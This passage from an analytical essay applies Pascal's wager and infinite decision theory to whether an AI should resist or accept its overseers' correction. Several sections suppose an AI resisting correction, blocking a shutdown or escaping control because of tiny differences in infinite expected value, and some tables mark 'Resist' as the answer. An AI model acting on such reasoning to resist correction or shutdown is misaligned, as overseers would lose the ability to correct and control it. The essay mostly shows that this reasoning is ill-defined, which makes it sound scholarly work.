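The Petrograd game is $1 better in every state, so its relative expectation is 1 and you should choose it.

This is helpful when an infinite expectation is common to both of the AI's acts. Suppose that, whatever the AI does, distant aliens will play a St. Petersburg game with blissful lives as the prizes, and that deferring would save 100 lives on Earth. Both acts have infinite expected value, but the aliens' game contributes the same number of lives to each in every state. The differences leave only the 100 lives, and the AI should defer. (If the table simply had ∞ in both rows, the difference would be ∞ − ∞ again. The AI would need to add a rule that identical outcomes differ by 0.)

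The infinities in the wager aren't common to both acts, so subtracting one act's payoffs from the other's doesn't remove them. If resisting brings an infinite gain on one hypothesis and an infinite loss on another, while deferring has finite payoffs on both, the differences are ∞ and −∞, and their probability-weighted sum is still undefined.

Martin Peterson found a similar failure with two games that each offer a free St. Petersburg game as a bonus. In one game you get the bonus if the first heads comes on toss two, which has a probability of 1/4, and in the other if it comes on toss three, which has a probability of 1/8. The better chance at the bonus is plainly worth more. But the difference in payoff is ∞ in one state and −∞ in the other, so Colyvan's method can't rank the games. An AI is in the same position if it thinks resisting would bring endless bliss on one hypothesis and deferring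 would bring it on another. Even if it finds one hypothesis twice as likely as the other, the relative expectation is undefined.

Meacham raises another difficulty. The probabilities of the states mustn't depend on the act, but in many natural descriptions of the AI's situation they do. For instance, the overseers are more likely to discover the flaw if the AI lets them look. Meacham avoids the problem by ignoring which state produces which outcome. He orders each act's outcomes from worst to best, then compares the worst with the worst and so on upwards. This works well for finite payoffs, which are the only ones he considers. In the AI's table, though, the worst outcome of resisting would still be −∞ and the best would still be ∞, and both would be compared with finite outcomes of deferring.

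In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek accept that relative expectation doesn't solve all the relevant problems, and they think the same of Paul Bartha's rival method.

### Adding infinitely many hypotheses

An AI could perhaps avoid this problem by leaving ∞ out of the table and considering only hypotheses with finite stakes, some of them enormous. But if there are infinitely many such hypotheses, adding up their gains and losses can create a different problem.

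Take the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., which adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Now keep exactly the same terms but put two negative ones after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + ...

Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it turns this into 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + ... Each term is half the corresponding term in the original series, so the total is about 0.35. The order matters because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. By taking more terms from one group early on, you can reach any total you like, which is known as the Riemann rearrangement theorem.

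In 2004, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek built a gamble on this series, called the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, you win 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and pay 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even. So you win $2 if heads comes on the first toss, pay $2 on the second, win about $2.67 on the third and pay $4 on the fourth. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the possible results contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value.

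The total may depend on the order in which these are added, though the order of the tosses may seem natural. Nover and Hájek imagine that the payoffs are on a stack of cards, one for each possible result. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the game is the same, but adding from the top of the stack may give a different total.

For an AI, the cards could be hypotheses about resisting. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gives its nth hypothesis a credence of 1/2ⁿ. If that hypothesis is true, resisting gains 2ⁿ/n units of value when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even. Deferring is worth 0. The AI then goes through the hypotheses in a repeating pattern, counting each exactly once.

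| Pattern | Total for resisting | Better act |
|---|---|---|
| One gain, then one loss | 0.69 | Resist |
| One gain, then two losses | 0.35 | Resist |
| One gain, then four losses | 0 | Neither |
| One gain, then eight losses | −0.35 | Defer |

The evidence and credences are the same in every row. Someone who wanted to show that the hypotheses cancel could choose the third pattern, but the other patterns are just as legitimate.

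The problem remains even when every gain is matched by an equally likely loss of the same size. Suppose that for each n, the AI gives a credence of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to gaining 2ⁿ units by resisting and the same credence to losing 2ⁿ. Each gain adds 1/2 to the expected value and each loss subtracts 1/2. If the AI pairs each gain with the loss of the same size, every pair sums to zero. But it could also set the first gain aside and pair the second gain with the first loss, the third gain with the second loss, and so on. These pairs also sum to zero and use up all the losses, leaving 1/2 in favour of resisting. Setting aside the first million gains would leave 500,000.

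Philosophers disagree about how to value such gambles. Kenny Easwaran argues that the Pasadena game is worth 0.69, because if you played it enough times, your average winnings would almost certainly be close to that. But Bartha describes a gamble with the same series of contributions whose average never settles, so Easwaran's solution doesn't cover every case. Terrence Fine proved that the standard axioms of decision theory are compatible with any finite value for the Pasadena game. Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, don't regard this result as a solution, because it would permit someone to prefer the Pasadena game to one that always pays $1 more. Their earlier paper, *Perplexing expectations*, suggests that extra axioms might determine the game's value.

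### An agent that considers every computable world

The Pasadena game's payoffs are carefully chosen, but de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that a similar failure is unavoidable for a class of idealized agents. The best known of these is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that can learn about any environment a computer could simulate.

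In de Blanc's setting, an agent acts, its environment sends back a perception, and this repeats forever. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and these probabilities don't shrink too fast. For example, the nth program in a list of all possible programs might get a probability proportional to 1/2ⁿ. A computer can approximate the agent's utility, which depends on the whole sequence of perceptions and has no upper or lower limit.

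De Blanc proves that every policy then has an undefined expected utility. The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce gigantic numbers. The largest number that any of the first n programs outputs eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. De Blanc uses these numbers to construct environments that match everything the agent has seen so far and then deliver at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments fall only at a rate a computer can calculate, so the utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, and the sum can't have a finite total. The same construction works for losses, and when both gains and losses are unlimited, the sum has no total, finite or infinite.

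Experience doesn't help, because the environments in the proof fit whatever the agent has observed. Even if an AI watched its overseers behave sensibly for a century, there would still be infinitely many programs in which the world stays the same until tomorrow and then becomes unimaginably good or bad.

The environments de Blanc constructs deliver the same perceptions whatever the agent does, so the difference between resisting and deferring is 0 in each of them, and they add nothing to the relative expectation. But a small change to the construction produces some environments that deliver the huge utility only if the agent resists, and others that deliver it only if the agent defers. The differences then grow without limit in both directions, and the relative expectation is undefined too.

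De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its own perceptions, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply and the answer would depend on the utility function. It could also have a utility function that no computer can approximate. He suggests that the simplest solution is a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad anything can be. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves in a related setting that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

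The theorem is about ideal agents, and no company trains a system that goes through every computable world. It matters for the wager because it suggests that even an AI with unlimited intelligence could not find out which side wins by considering all the far-fetched hypotheses. With an unbounded utility function of this kind, considering all of them leaves the question without an answer.

Even when every policy has a definite value, there may be no best one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent that should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. If the action were accepting correction, an AI that followed this reasoning at every step would never accept it. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the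 future can make only a small difference to utility.

### When hypotheses can be paired off

Pairing gains with losses doesn't affect the total when the AI has a finite number of hypotheses with finite stakes, since a finite sum is the same in any order. The same is true of infinitely many hypotheses if the expected gains and the expected losses each have a finite total. If both totals are infinite, the result depends on which pairs we choose. Martin may well be right that we can conceive of an opposing god for every god, but that doesn't show that the sum is zero.

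Winning every individual comparison isn't enough to justify a choice either. *Exchange paradox* describes a game in which two players receive envelopes of money, each with the same probability of getting any given amount. Whatever amount you find, you expect to gain by swapping, and so does your opponent. The paper argues that these separate expectations don't justify swapping, because the decision depends on their sum, which doesn't converge. Likewise, an AI might pair each hypothesis in favour of resisting correction with one against, find that the first slightly outweighs the second in every pair, and still have no reason to resist.

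To get a zero, the AI needs a reason to prefer one way of adding. Wilkinson (2026) offers one in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. He considers a future in which life spreads to more and more isolated parts of the universe and could turn out mostly happy or mostly miserable. Even if every possible amount of happiness is just as likely as the same amount of misery, the expected value is undefined, because enormous totals aren't improbable enough. Wilkinson proposes starting at the median outcome and working outwards towards the best and worst outcomes at the same rate. For a perfectly symmetric gamble, the gains and losses then balance at every stage, so the total is 0. He argues that this order isn't arbitrary, because no other order gives every symmetric gamble the value at its centre.

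This is the most convincing defence of pairing, although it covers only finite outcomes and has a drawback. Under Wilkinson's rule, any increase in the chance that such a future is happy rather than miserable, however slight, is worth more than any finite benefit. An AI following the rule would therefore have to resist, however large the finite loss, if it thought resisting made the happy future even slightly more likely, and would have to defer if it thought the same about deferring.

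## How exact the balance must be

Wilkinson's rule makes even a slight difference in probability decisive, but it covers only finite outcomes. Some theories can also add up infinite outcomes, and they have the same consequence. They start from the intuition behind Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule, that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance of the same good.

In the blog post *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines two doors at the gates of heaven. Door A leads straight into heaven, while door B gives you a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven and otherwise annihilates you. In the extended real numbers, both doors have infinite expected utility, so someone who maximizes expected utility should be happy with either. Askell thinks that if you prefer door A even slightly, you have rejected the claim that every god offering an infinite reward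 is an equally good bet.

Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, give a matching case with chances of 0.000001 and 0.999999. In another of their cases, both heavens are certain but one is better. The first repeats a mildly happy moment forever, such as enjoying a decent meal, and the second repeats one of the most joyful moments of your life. If the first is worth 1 unit a day and the second 100, you should obviously choose the second, though both add up to ∞. Hájek and Jackson say probability should matter more with infinite stakes than with finite ones, because there is much more to lose.

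Schlesinger's rule picks door A. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) thinks the rule is right but says it looks ad hoc unless it follows from a general theory of preference. The rule also covers only different chances of the same prize, so it gives no guidance if resisting correction makes both endless bliss and endless suffering more likely. An AI in that position needs a way to subtract one from the other.

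### Arithmetic with ω

One way is to replace ∞ with a number that obeys ordinary algebra. Hájek uses the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway constructed in stages. Conway defines each new number by two sets of earlier numbers, a lower set and an upper set, and the new number lies between them. Both sets are empty for 0. For 1, the lower set contains only 0 and the upper set is empty. After infinitely many stages, the construction produces ω, whose lower set contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on and whose upper set is empty. ω is greater than every real number. The same stage produces 1/ω, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Later stages produce ω + 1, ω/2, 2ω and ω².

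In this system, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0. If heaven is worth ω and annihilation is worth 0, door A is worth ω and door B is worth only a billionth of ω. (The hyperreal numbers, which come from a field called nonstandard analysis, would also work. Hájek prefers Conway's system because he finds it ingenious and easy to use.)

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2021) build a full decision theory on surreal numbers and use it to rank gambles that have no value in the extended reals. A 0.9 chance of ω with a 0.1 chance of −ω is worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω. Swapping the two chances gives −0.8ω, which is worse. In their version of the many-gods problem, acts have values such as 0.7ω + 10.

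### Net infinite chance

Chen and Rubio don't discuss correction, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an act leads to an infinite good worth ω with probability g, to an infinite bad worth −ω with probability b, and otherwise to something finite. Its expected utility is

gω − bω + f = (g − b)ω + f,

where f is the contribution of the finite outcomes. The number g − b is the act's net infinite chance, meaning the probability of an infinite good given the act minus the probability of an equally large infinite bad. Write N for this number. Then

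value of resisting − value of deferring = (N for resisting − N for deferring) × ω + (f for resisting − f for deferring).

The difference between the two Ns is the residual asymmetry, or what remains after the AI has set the opposed hypotheses against each other. Finite reasons decide only if this difference is exactly 0, because the ω term then disappears. If it is any other real number, they have no influence, however small the number is. If dω were less than some finite number n for a tiny positive d, then ω would be less than n/d, which is impossible because n/d is finite. Like Chen and Rubio's character Theresa, who can't be paid to switch her wager, an AI with a positive residual asymmetry couldn't be paid to accept correction.

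The residual asymmetry can just as easily be negative. If it is −10⁻¹², the AI should defer, even if resisting would let it finish the most valuable finite project anyone has ever given it.

The table below shows three constructed cases.

| Case | N for resisting | N for deferring | Residual asymmetry | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both acts have infinite prospects | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2 | 0 | Follow finite reasons |
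| Overseers are better at keeping good systems | 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁶ = 0 | (5 × 10⁻⁷) − (3 × 10⁻⁷) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −2 × 10⁻⁷ | Defer |
| Deferring leaves only a slim chance of bliss | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Resist |

In the case with better overseers, the AI thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of producing endless bliss if left alone and the same chance of having a flaw that produces endless suffering. The overseers would leave a good system unchanged half the time and a flawed one 30% of the time, and a system they changed would have only finite effects. The infinite gain and loss from resisting cancel, but finite reasons still don't decide the matter, because deferring makes endless bliss more likely than endless suffering. Someone making the many-gods reply must therefore show both that every infinite reward from resisting is matched by an equally likely punishment and that deferring has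 no infinite advantage or disadvantage.

An AI would have trouble recognizing a perfect balance. In the floating-point arithmetic that most software uses, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes out as about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. If these numbers were an AI's credences, the rounding error multiplied by ω would outweigh every finite consideration. The AI could treat all differences below some threshold as 0, but it would no longer be maximizing expected utility in this theory.

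### Adding up the periods

Jackson and Rogers get similar results without infinite numbers. They assume that a finite being can live forever but can enjoy only finite pleasure at any moment. An endless reward then has a finite value per period. They multiply this value by the credence and compare the totals for different choices as the number of periods grows without limit.

This shows how a tiny difference comes to dominate. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the infinite good is worth one unit per second, that resisting has a net infinite chance 10⁻¹² higher than deferring, and that resisting has a finite cost of 10⁶ units. After T seconds the expected advantage of resisting is 10⁻¹² × T. It equals the cost when

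10⁻¹² × T = 10⁶, so T = 10¹⁸.

Resisting pulls ahead after about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, and its lead then grows forever. If the overseers raise the penalty to 10¹² units, this only postpones the crossover to 10²⁴ seconds. Reducing the difference in chances from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ also only postpones it.

A mere delay doesn't have this effect. Suppose that deferring would put off the infinite good by a century without making it any less likely, and that the good is worth one unit a day. Deferring then loses 36,525 units. A trillion years later the gap is still 36,525 units, because both futures gain one unit a day after the first century. Once the AI multiplies this loss by its credence, it has a finite expected loss that it can weigh against ordinary reasons to defer.

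In Jackson and Rogers's main example, a man called Peter is choosing among eight simplified worldviews. According to each, people who choose it will receive a reward. According to all except universalism, the view that everyone goes to heaven, people who don't choose it will receive a punishment.

| Worldview | Credence | Reward per year | Punishment per year | Duration | Long-run expected value per year of choosing it |
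|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 0.6 |
| Universalism | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | endless | 0.6 |
| Plato | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years | 0.6 |
| Buddhism | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years | 0.6 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | endless | 1.2 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | endless | 1.2 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | endless | 1.5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | endless | 0.9 |

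Atheism is well ahead for the first hundred years because Peter finds it the most likely. After 10,000 years Plato and Buddhism share the lead. (The paper puts atheism last here with −239,500, but the entries in atheism's row add up to −139,500, so universalism is last.) Buddhism leads after 100 trillion years. In the long run only the worldviews with endless rewards or punishments matter, and Islam leads. If Peter chooses Islam, universalism contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units a year and Islam contributes 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. The possible punishments from Mormonism, Hinduism and Christianity subtract 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, leaving 1.5. The same calculation for every row gives the ratio 2:2:2:2:4:4:5:3, in the order of the table.

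The ranking of Peter's choices and the differences between them are meaningful, but the ratio isn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Islam is two and a half times as good a choice as atheism. Universalism adds 2 to every row, because everyone goes to heaven whatever Peter chooses. If 0.1 of his credence moves from atheism to universalism, the ratio becomes 16:16:16:16:22:22:25:19, and Islam's figure is only about one and a half times atheism's. If universalism is left out, every row is negative. In both cases the ranking stays the same, and Islam's lead over atheism stays at 0.9 units a year.

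For an AI, universalism corresponds to a reward it receives whether it resists or defers. A high credence in such a reward makes the two acts look nearly equal when compared by ratio, but it doesn't change the difference between them.

The method needs rewards that settle into a pattern. Jackson and Rogers handle a heaven with a repeating pattern of good and bad days by taking the average. If the days never fall into any pattern, the method may give no answer. They don't consider this a serious problem, since it isn't clear before applying the method how anyone should rank such a heaven.

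### Measuring from the worst outcome

Bartha keeps infinite numbers out of the comparison by working with ratios. For ordinary utilities, the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base point Z, is

(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

Z is the zero point from which A and B are measured, and it must be no better than either. If Z is worth 0, A is worth 3 and B is worth 10, then A scores 0.3 relative to B, meaning you would be indifferent between A for sure and a 0.3 chance of B with Z otherwise. Bartha extends the idea to infinite goods by starting from preferences like these. A is infinitely good relative to B if you would give up B for any chance of A, however slight, with Z otherwise.

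Bartha's rule is to maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome. In Pascal's table, salvation scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so the value of each act is its probability of salvation. If two rival gods offer the same reward, the rule favors the likelier one. The symmetry in the many-gods objection therefore holds only if the two probabilities are equal. Bartha thinks the objection is useful because it exposes a hidden assumption in Pascal's argument, that every other route to an infinite reward has a probability of 0. The AI's original table relied on the same hidden assumption.

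With infinite losses in the table, the base point has to be the worst outcome. Take the AI that gives credence p to endless bliss from resisting and q to endless suffering from resisting, while deferring has only finite results. Bliss scores 1 and suffering scores 0. Let s be the score of an ordinary finite outcome. Then resisting scores p + (1 − p − q)s and deferring scores s, so resisting is better when

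p(1 − s) > q × s.

| Score s of a finite outcome | What it means | When the AI resists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No chance of bliss is worth any risk of endless suffering | Never, if q is positive |
| 0 | Any chance of bliss, however slight, is worth any risk of endless suffering | Always, if p is positive |
| ½ | Suffering is as far below ordinary life as bliss is above it | When p is greater than q |

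Bartha recommends a score of 1. He calls the principle behind it the Parallax Postulate, after the way the most distant stars seem to keep their positions as the earth goes round the sun. On this principle, an ordinary life and heaven, seen from hell, are both so much better that you wouldn't risk the ordinary life to get heaven. He treats the postulate as prudent advice that others may reject, and he works out the case with a score of 0 for those who do.

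His definitions also allow a score of ½, which comes from valuing the outcomes at ω, 0 and −ω. This is the only row where the AI compares net infinite chances. An AI that followed Bartha's advice would look only at endless suffering, and it would defer even if bliss were a million times more likely. Other considerations could still decide only if the acts carried exactly the same risk of endless suffering.

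An exact tie is also less helpful here than with ω. The scores treat all finite outcomes alike, so they can't show which act has the better finite consequences. For ties, Bartha suggests dropping any act that another act dominates and recalculating from a higher base point. But resisting is better than deferring if it brings bliss and worse if it brings suffering, so neither act dominates the other and the tie remains. The AI would need a further rule before its finite reasons could count.

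### Infinite stakes of different sizes

So far the infinite gain and loss have been equally large. If the gain is worth G units per period and the loss costs L units per period, and deferring has no infinite prospects, resisting is balanced when

credence in the gain × G = credence in the loss × L.

Suppose an AI gives a credence of one in a million to creating minds that are mildly happy forever, at 1 unit a day, and one in 100 million to creating minds in agony forever, at 100 units a day. The expected happiness and the expected agony are both 10⁻⁶ units a day, so they balance. If the agony is 101 units a day instead, the AI should defer, whatever the finite benefits of resisting.

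Equal credences are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cancellation. In Peter's case, Islam beats Mormonism and Hinduism at the same credence because its hell is twice as bad. An argument that the AI's infinities cancel has to cover how good the bliss is and how bad the suffering is, as well as how likely each is.

The problem gets worse if one infinity is of a higher order than the other. No finite multiple of ω reaches ω², which is ω times as large as ω, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of ω² is worth more than ω for certain. Askell says the larger infinity also dominates when infinite amounts differ in cardinality (the mathematical measure of a set's size), and suspects that supernatural hypotheses are more likely than scientific ones to offer the larger kind.

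But no supernatural hypothesis is needed. For example, one hypothesis could be that there is a constant population of blissful minds, and another that there is a population of suffering minds that grows by one each day. After T days, the total bliss is proportional to T, while the total suffering is roughly proportional to T²/2. If the AI has a credence of 0.1 in the bliss and 10⁻²⁰ in the suffering, the expected suffering exceeds the expected bliss after about 2 × 10¹⁹ days, and the gap keeps growing.

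Jackson and Rogers note that if there were no limit to how much utility someone could experience in a finite time, a "super-worldview" could promise so much pleasure that it would win even at an extremely low credence. To prevent this, they assume that pleasure at each moment is finite. This assumption works for a single person choosing a religion, but not for an AI that counts the welfare of everyone it might create, because the number of minds can grow without limit even if each mind's pleasure can't.

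With several orders of infinity, an act's expected utility has the form

N₂ω² + N₁ω + f,

with a further term for each higher order. The AI compares the acts at the highest order first and moves down only if they are exactly equal. Finite reasons for accepting correction therefore matter only if the acts balance at every order above them. An AI that had matched its ordinary heavens and hells perfectly would still have to resist, or defer, because of a one-in-a-googol difference one level up.

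Bartha's Parallax Postulate offers a way to limit this. He imagines two gods, Argle, who offers an endless life in which every moment is finitely happy, and Bargle, who offers one in which every moment is infinitely happy. From an earthly base point, Argle's heaven is already infinitely good. Someone who accepts the postulate therefore chooses the likelier god, and won't give up a good chance of Argle's heaven for a slim chance of Bargle's. Bartha's main alternative to the postulate is to prefer Bargle at any positive credence. The postulate fits common sense about heaven and would stop a growing population from dominating a constant one, but it still requires an exact balance of probabilities between the acts.

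### Infinitesimal credences

A real-valued difference always outweighs finite reasons, but an infinitesimal one might not, so the AI would have to weigh the infinite stake against its ordinary reasons. Since 1/ω × ω = 1, a residual asymmetry of 50/ω in favour of resisting is worth only 50 units. If the finite case for deferring is worth 100 units, the AI should defer. If the asymmetry is 500/ω, it should resist.

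Hájek credits Graham Oppy with suggesting that God's existence might deserve an infinitesimal credence. There are infinitely many incompatible hypotheses about which god to wager for, and with no reason to favour any of them, you might spread your credence evenly, giving each an infinitesimal share. An even spread is fairly plausible for gods who care whether machines obey. It's harder to defend for endless computation, which physicists have analysed in some detail, or for the possibility that training has given an AI the wrong values.

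Even if infinitesimal credences are reasonable, they must be small enough to offset the stake. A credence of 1/ω reduces a stake of ω to 1, but it reduces ω² only to ω, which is still infinite. Chen and Rubio's framework allows such credences to overturn the advantage of a higher infinity, so the result depends on which infinitesimal credence and which infinite reward the AI assigns. Nobody has proposed a good way to measure either. Hájek describes a two-part scale of earthly and heavenly value, on which any increase in heavenly expectation outweighs any earthly gain. On that scale, giving heaven only an infinitesimal chance does not avoid the wager.

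### The price of finer comparisons

Hájek mainly objects that these repairs make the reward no longer the best thing possible. Pascal held that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it, but ω + 1 is greater than ω, 2ω is greater still, and ω² is infinitely greater than both. In Hájek's view, this leaves Pascal's defenders with a dilemma. If they use ∞, the coin-toss objection shows that the argument is invalid, but if they use ω, heaven is vastly inferior to other conceivable rewards, which are vastly inferior to others, without end.

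Jackson and Rogers are willing to give up the idea that salvation is unsurpassable, and they regard this as a problem for Pascal's theology more than for the wager. Hájek and Jackson report two other replies. Michael Rota suggests that human beings, given their present nature, may be unable to receive anything better than salvation, though we can imagine greater goods. Sylvia Wenmackers points out that larger numbers can exist without corresponding rewards. Bartha thinks his own theory avoids the dilemma because he describes salvation only as infinitely good relative to every earthly outcome and never assigns it a number that something else could exceed.

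An AI need not believe that its infinite good is unsurpassable, because endless blissful lives are very good even if slightly happier ones are possible. Hájek's complaint should still worry its designers for a practical reason. If there is always a higher order of infinity, there is always another level at which the acts might fail to balance, and the AI can never be sure that it has reached the last one.

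Ordinary utilities represent which gambles someone would accept. Bartha objected in 2007 that surreal utilities have no such straightforward interpretation, and that Hájek hadn't shown why anyone should maximize expected surreal utility. Chen and Rubio have since proved a representation theorem for surreal utilities, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected surreal utility. This largely answers Bartha's objection, though it doesn't show that any real agent has such preferences or ought to have them.

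The wager also loses what made it striking, a conclusion that was supposed to hold at any positive credence. Under Chen and Rubio's theory, what you should do depends on how you divide your credence among the rival hypotheses. Jackson and Rogers accept that their version no longer favours Christianity automatically.

Chen and Rubio's theory covers only a finite number of possible states. Giving ω − ω a value doesn't settle the order in which to add infinitely many gains and losses, so the rearrangement problem in the Pasadena game remains. An AI with ten hypotheses about correction could calculate its residual asymmetry exactly, but if it considered every hypothesis a computer could generate, the asymmetry might be undefined.

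## Whether equal credences can be justified

An AI's finite reasons for deferring count only if its infinite prospects balance exactly. In the simplest case, this means the AI gives the same credence to an infinite gain from resisting as to an equally large loss from resisting. It needs some reason to assign equal credences.

In *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, Askell answers the objection that God is just as likely to reward non-belief as belief. She finds it highly unlikely that the two credences would be exactly the same, and asks, "What could be the evidential basis for this perfect symmetry?" She adds that a real tie wouldn't refute the wager, because you would still need a tie-breaker or a coin toss. An AI whose infinite prospects cancel to zero can use its finite reasons as the tie-breaker, but it would find it harder to justify the equal credences that a tie requires.

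### Having no reason to favour either side

People can have a credence of ½ in heads for two different reasons. The coin may have landed heads in about half of several thousand tosses, which is evidence that heads and tails are equally likely, or they may know nothing about its bias and have no evidence either way. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, uses this contrast to question whether someone with so little evidence needs a precise credence.

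An AI's credences about infinite outcomes are like those about the unknown coin. There are no data on how often AIs that escape correction produce endless bliss or endless suffering, and nobody has described a mechanism that would make the two equally common. An argument for equal credences therefore has to start from ignorance.

The principle of indifference is the usual way to justify equal credences when you are ignorant. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, states it for propositions that are evidentially symmetric, which roughly means that you have no more reason to believe one than another. If several mutually exclusive propositions are evidentially symmetric for you, the principle requires you to give each the same credence, on the assumption that one of them is true.

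Equal credences are hard to justify because they depend on how you divide up the possibilities. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each book has a cover of a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", your credence in red should be ½, but if you divide them into red, blue, yellow and so on through n colours, it should be 1/n.

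An AI's equal credences can likewise depend on how it divides the possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that it assumes resisting will lead to endless bliss or endless suffering. If it divides the possibilities into these two, each gets ½ and they cancel. But there may be two ways for the suffering to come about, one in which the AI misjudges which minds are suffering and one in which its copies fight an endless war. If it divides the possibilities into three, bliss gets ⅓ and suffering gets ⅔, so the AI should defer, whatever finite loss that brings. If it instead distinguishes two routes to bliss and only one to suffering, it should resist, whatever finite loss that brings. In everyday decisions, such choices of description often make little difference, but here they determine whether the AI should resist.

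Many philosophers have concluded from examples like the bookshelf that we should give up the principle. Greaves thinks this goes too far. Researchers who analyse medical trials commonly begin with a "flat" prior, which applies some form of indifference, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about a test result. Greaves concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be true, although nobody yet knows exactly how to state it. If so, the many-gods reply works only if that version covers the AI's hypotheses.

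### The many-muggers reply

The most detailed recent defence of symmetry concerns Nick Bostrom's version of Pascal's Mugging, in which the mugger offers Pascal a reward instead of threatening him. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. The mugger claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for his wallet. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer has an expected value of 100 days of bliss. As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a stranger points out that somebody else in the alley might give him the same reward for refusing.

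Hiller and Hasan call a possibility salient when you have included it in your calculation of expected utility. The mugger's trick is to make the remote possibilities on one side salient while leaving those on the other side out. They allow you to discount a newly salient possibility under these conditions:

1. There is a symmetrical possibility that you had left out, and it cancels the expected value of the new one.
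2. If the new possibilities form a series, you can match them one-to-one with a symmetrical series that you had left out.
3. From your own position, you have no reason to give either set a greater overall expected value than the other.

A small probability is not enough by itself to justify assuming that an equally likely opposite outcome cancels it. Pascal should still count the slight risk that a frivolous drive makes climate change worse, because driving is more likely to do harm than good. He should also move away if he thinks the mugger might knock him out. That risk could be divided into trillions of tiny ones, each covering a fraction of a second, but moving away would reduce every one of them, and none is balanced by an equal chance that moving away gets him knocked out.

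The third condition is again about having no reason to favour either side. The stranger admits that some possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, and that Pascal should perhaps accept if the totals really differ.

With finite stakes, this is a small concession. In Bostrom's story, as Hájek and Jackson retell it, the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger's offer is worth 100 expected days, so Pascal can keep his wallet as long as refusing is worth at least 99 apart from the money. The two sides have to match only to within 1%, but an AI with an infinite stake has no such margin. The one-to-one matching also helps less when there are infinitely many possibilities, since the total can then depend on how the AI pairs them.

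Hiller and Hasan don't discuss correction, but their conditions fit some versions of the wager very well. An AI might receive an anonymous message promising that if it blocks tonight's shutdown, the beings who run our universe as a simulation will create endless bliss. It can think of other simulators who would do the same if it ignored the message. It also has a reason to distrust the offer, similar to one Hiller and Hasan give in the case of Pascal's mugger. They argue that someone with the mugger's supposed powers would be unlikely to need Pascal's wallet, so the attempted mugging is evidence against the powers. Likewise, beings who can create endless bliss probably don't need a particular server to stay on overnight, and a human trying to manipulate the AI is a much better explanation of the message.

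The conditions fit Dyson's Wager badly. An AI that thinks escaping correction would let it run positronium computers forever expects escape to give it control over what it builds, and thinks correction might take this control away. It isn't imagining a strange being who happens to reward escape. Whether control makes endless bliss or endless suffering more likely is a causal question, like whether stepping back makes the mugger's punch less likely. By Hiller and Hasan's standard, the AI shouldn't discount a difference between the two probabilities just because they are small.

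### An inability to judge

Duncan thinks a responsible person shouldn't find the Christian-favouring god any more likely than the skeptic-favouring one. He reaches this view by weighing the evidence for each god rather than arguing from ignorance.

Duncan thinks scripture gives the Christian god a slight advantage, though he considers it weak evidence. Moral considerations count against both gods, because a morally perfect being wouldn't deny people salvation for innocent beliefs. Duncan compares denying it to a teacher giving Halloween candy to everyone except a child with red hair. He puts the probability of each god at no more than a small fraction of 1%.

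But the skeptic-favouring god is a little less unjust. Pascal's argument is for people who lack sufficient evidence that God exists, and a god who rewards skeptics at least rewards them for respecting that lack of evidence. This moral reason to favour the skeptics' god competes with the scriptural support for the other god, and Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh the two precisely enough to detect a difference of, say, 0.001%.

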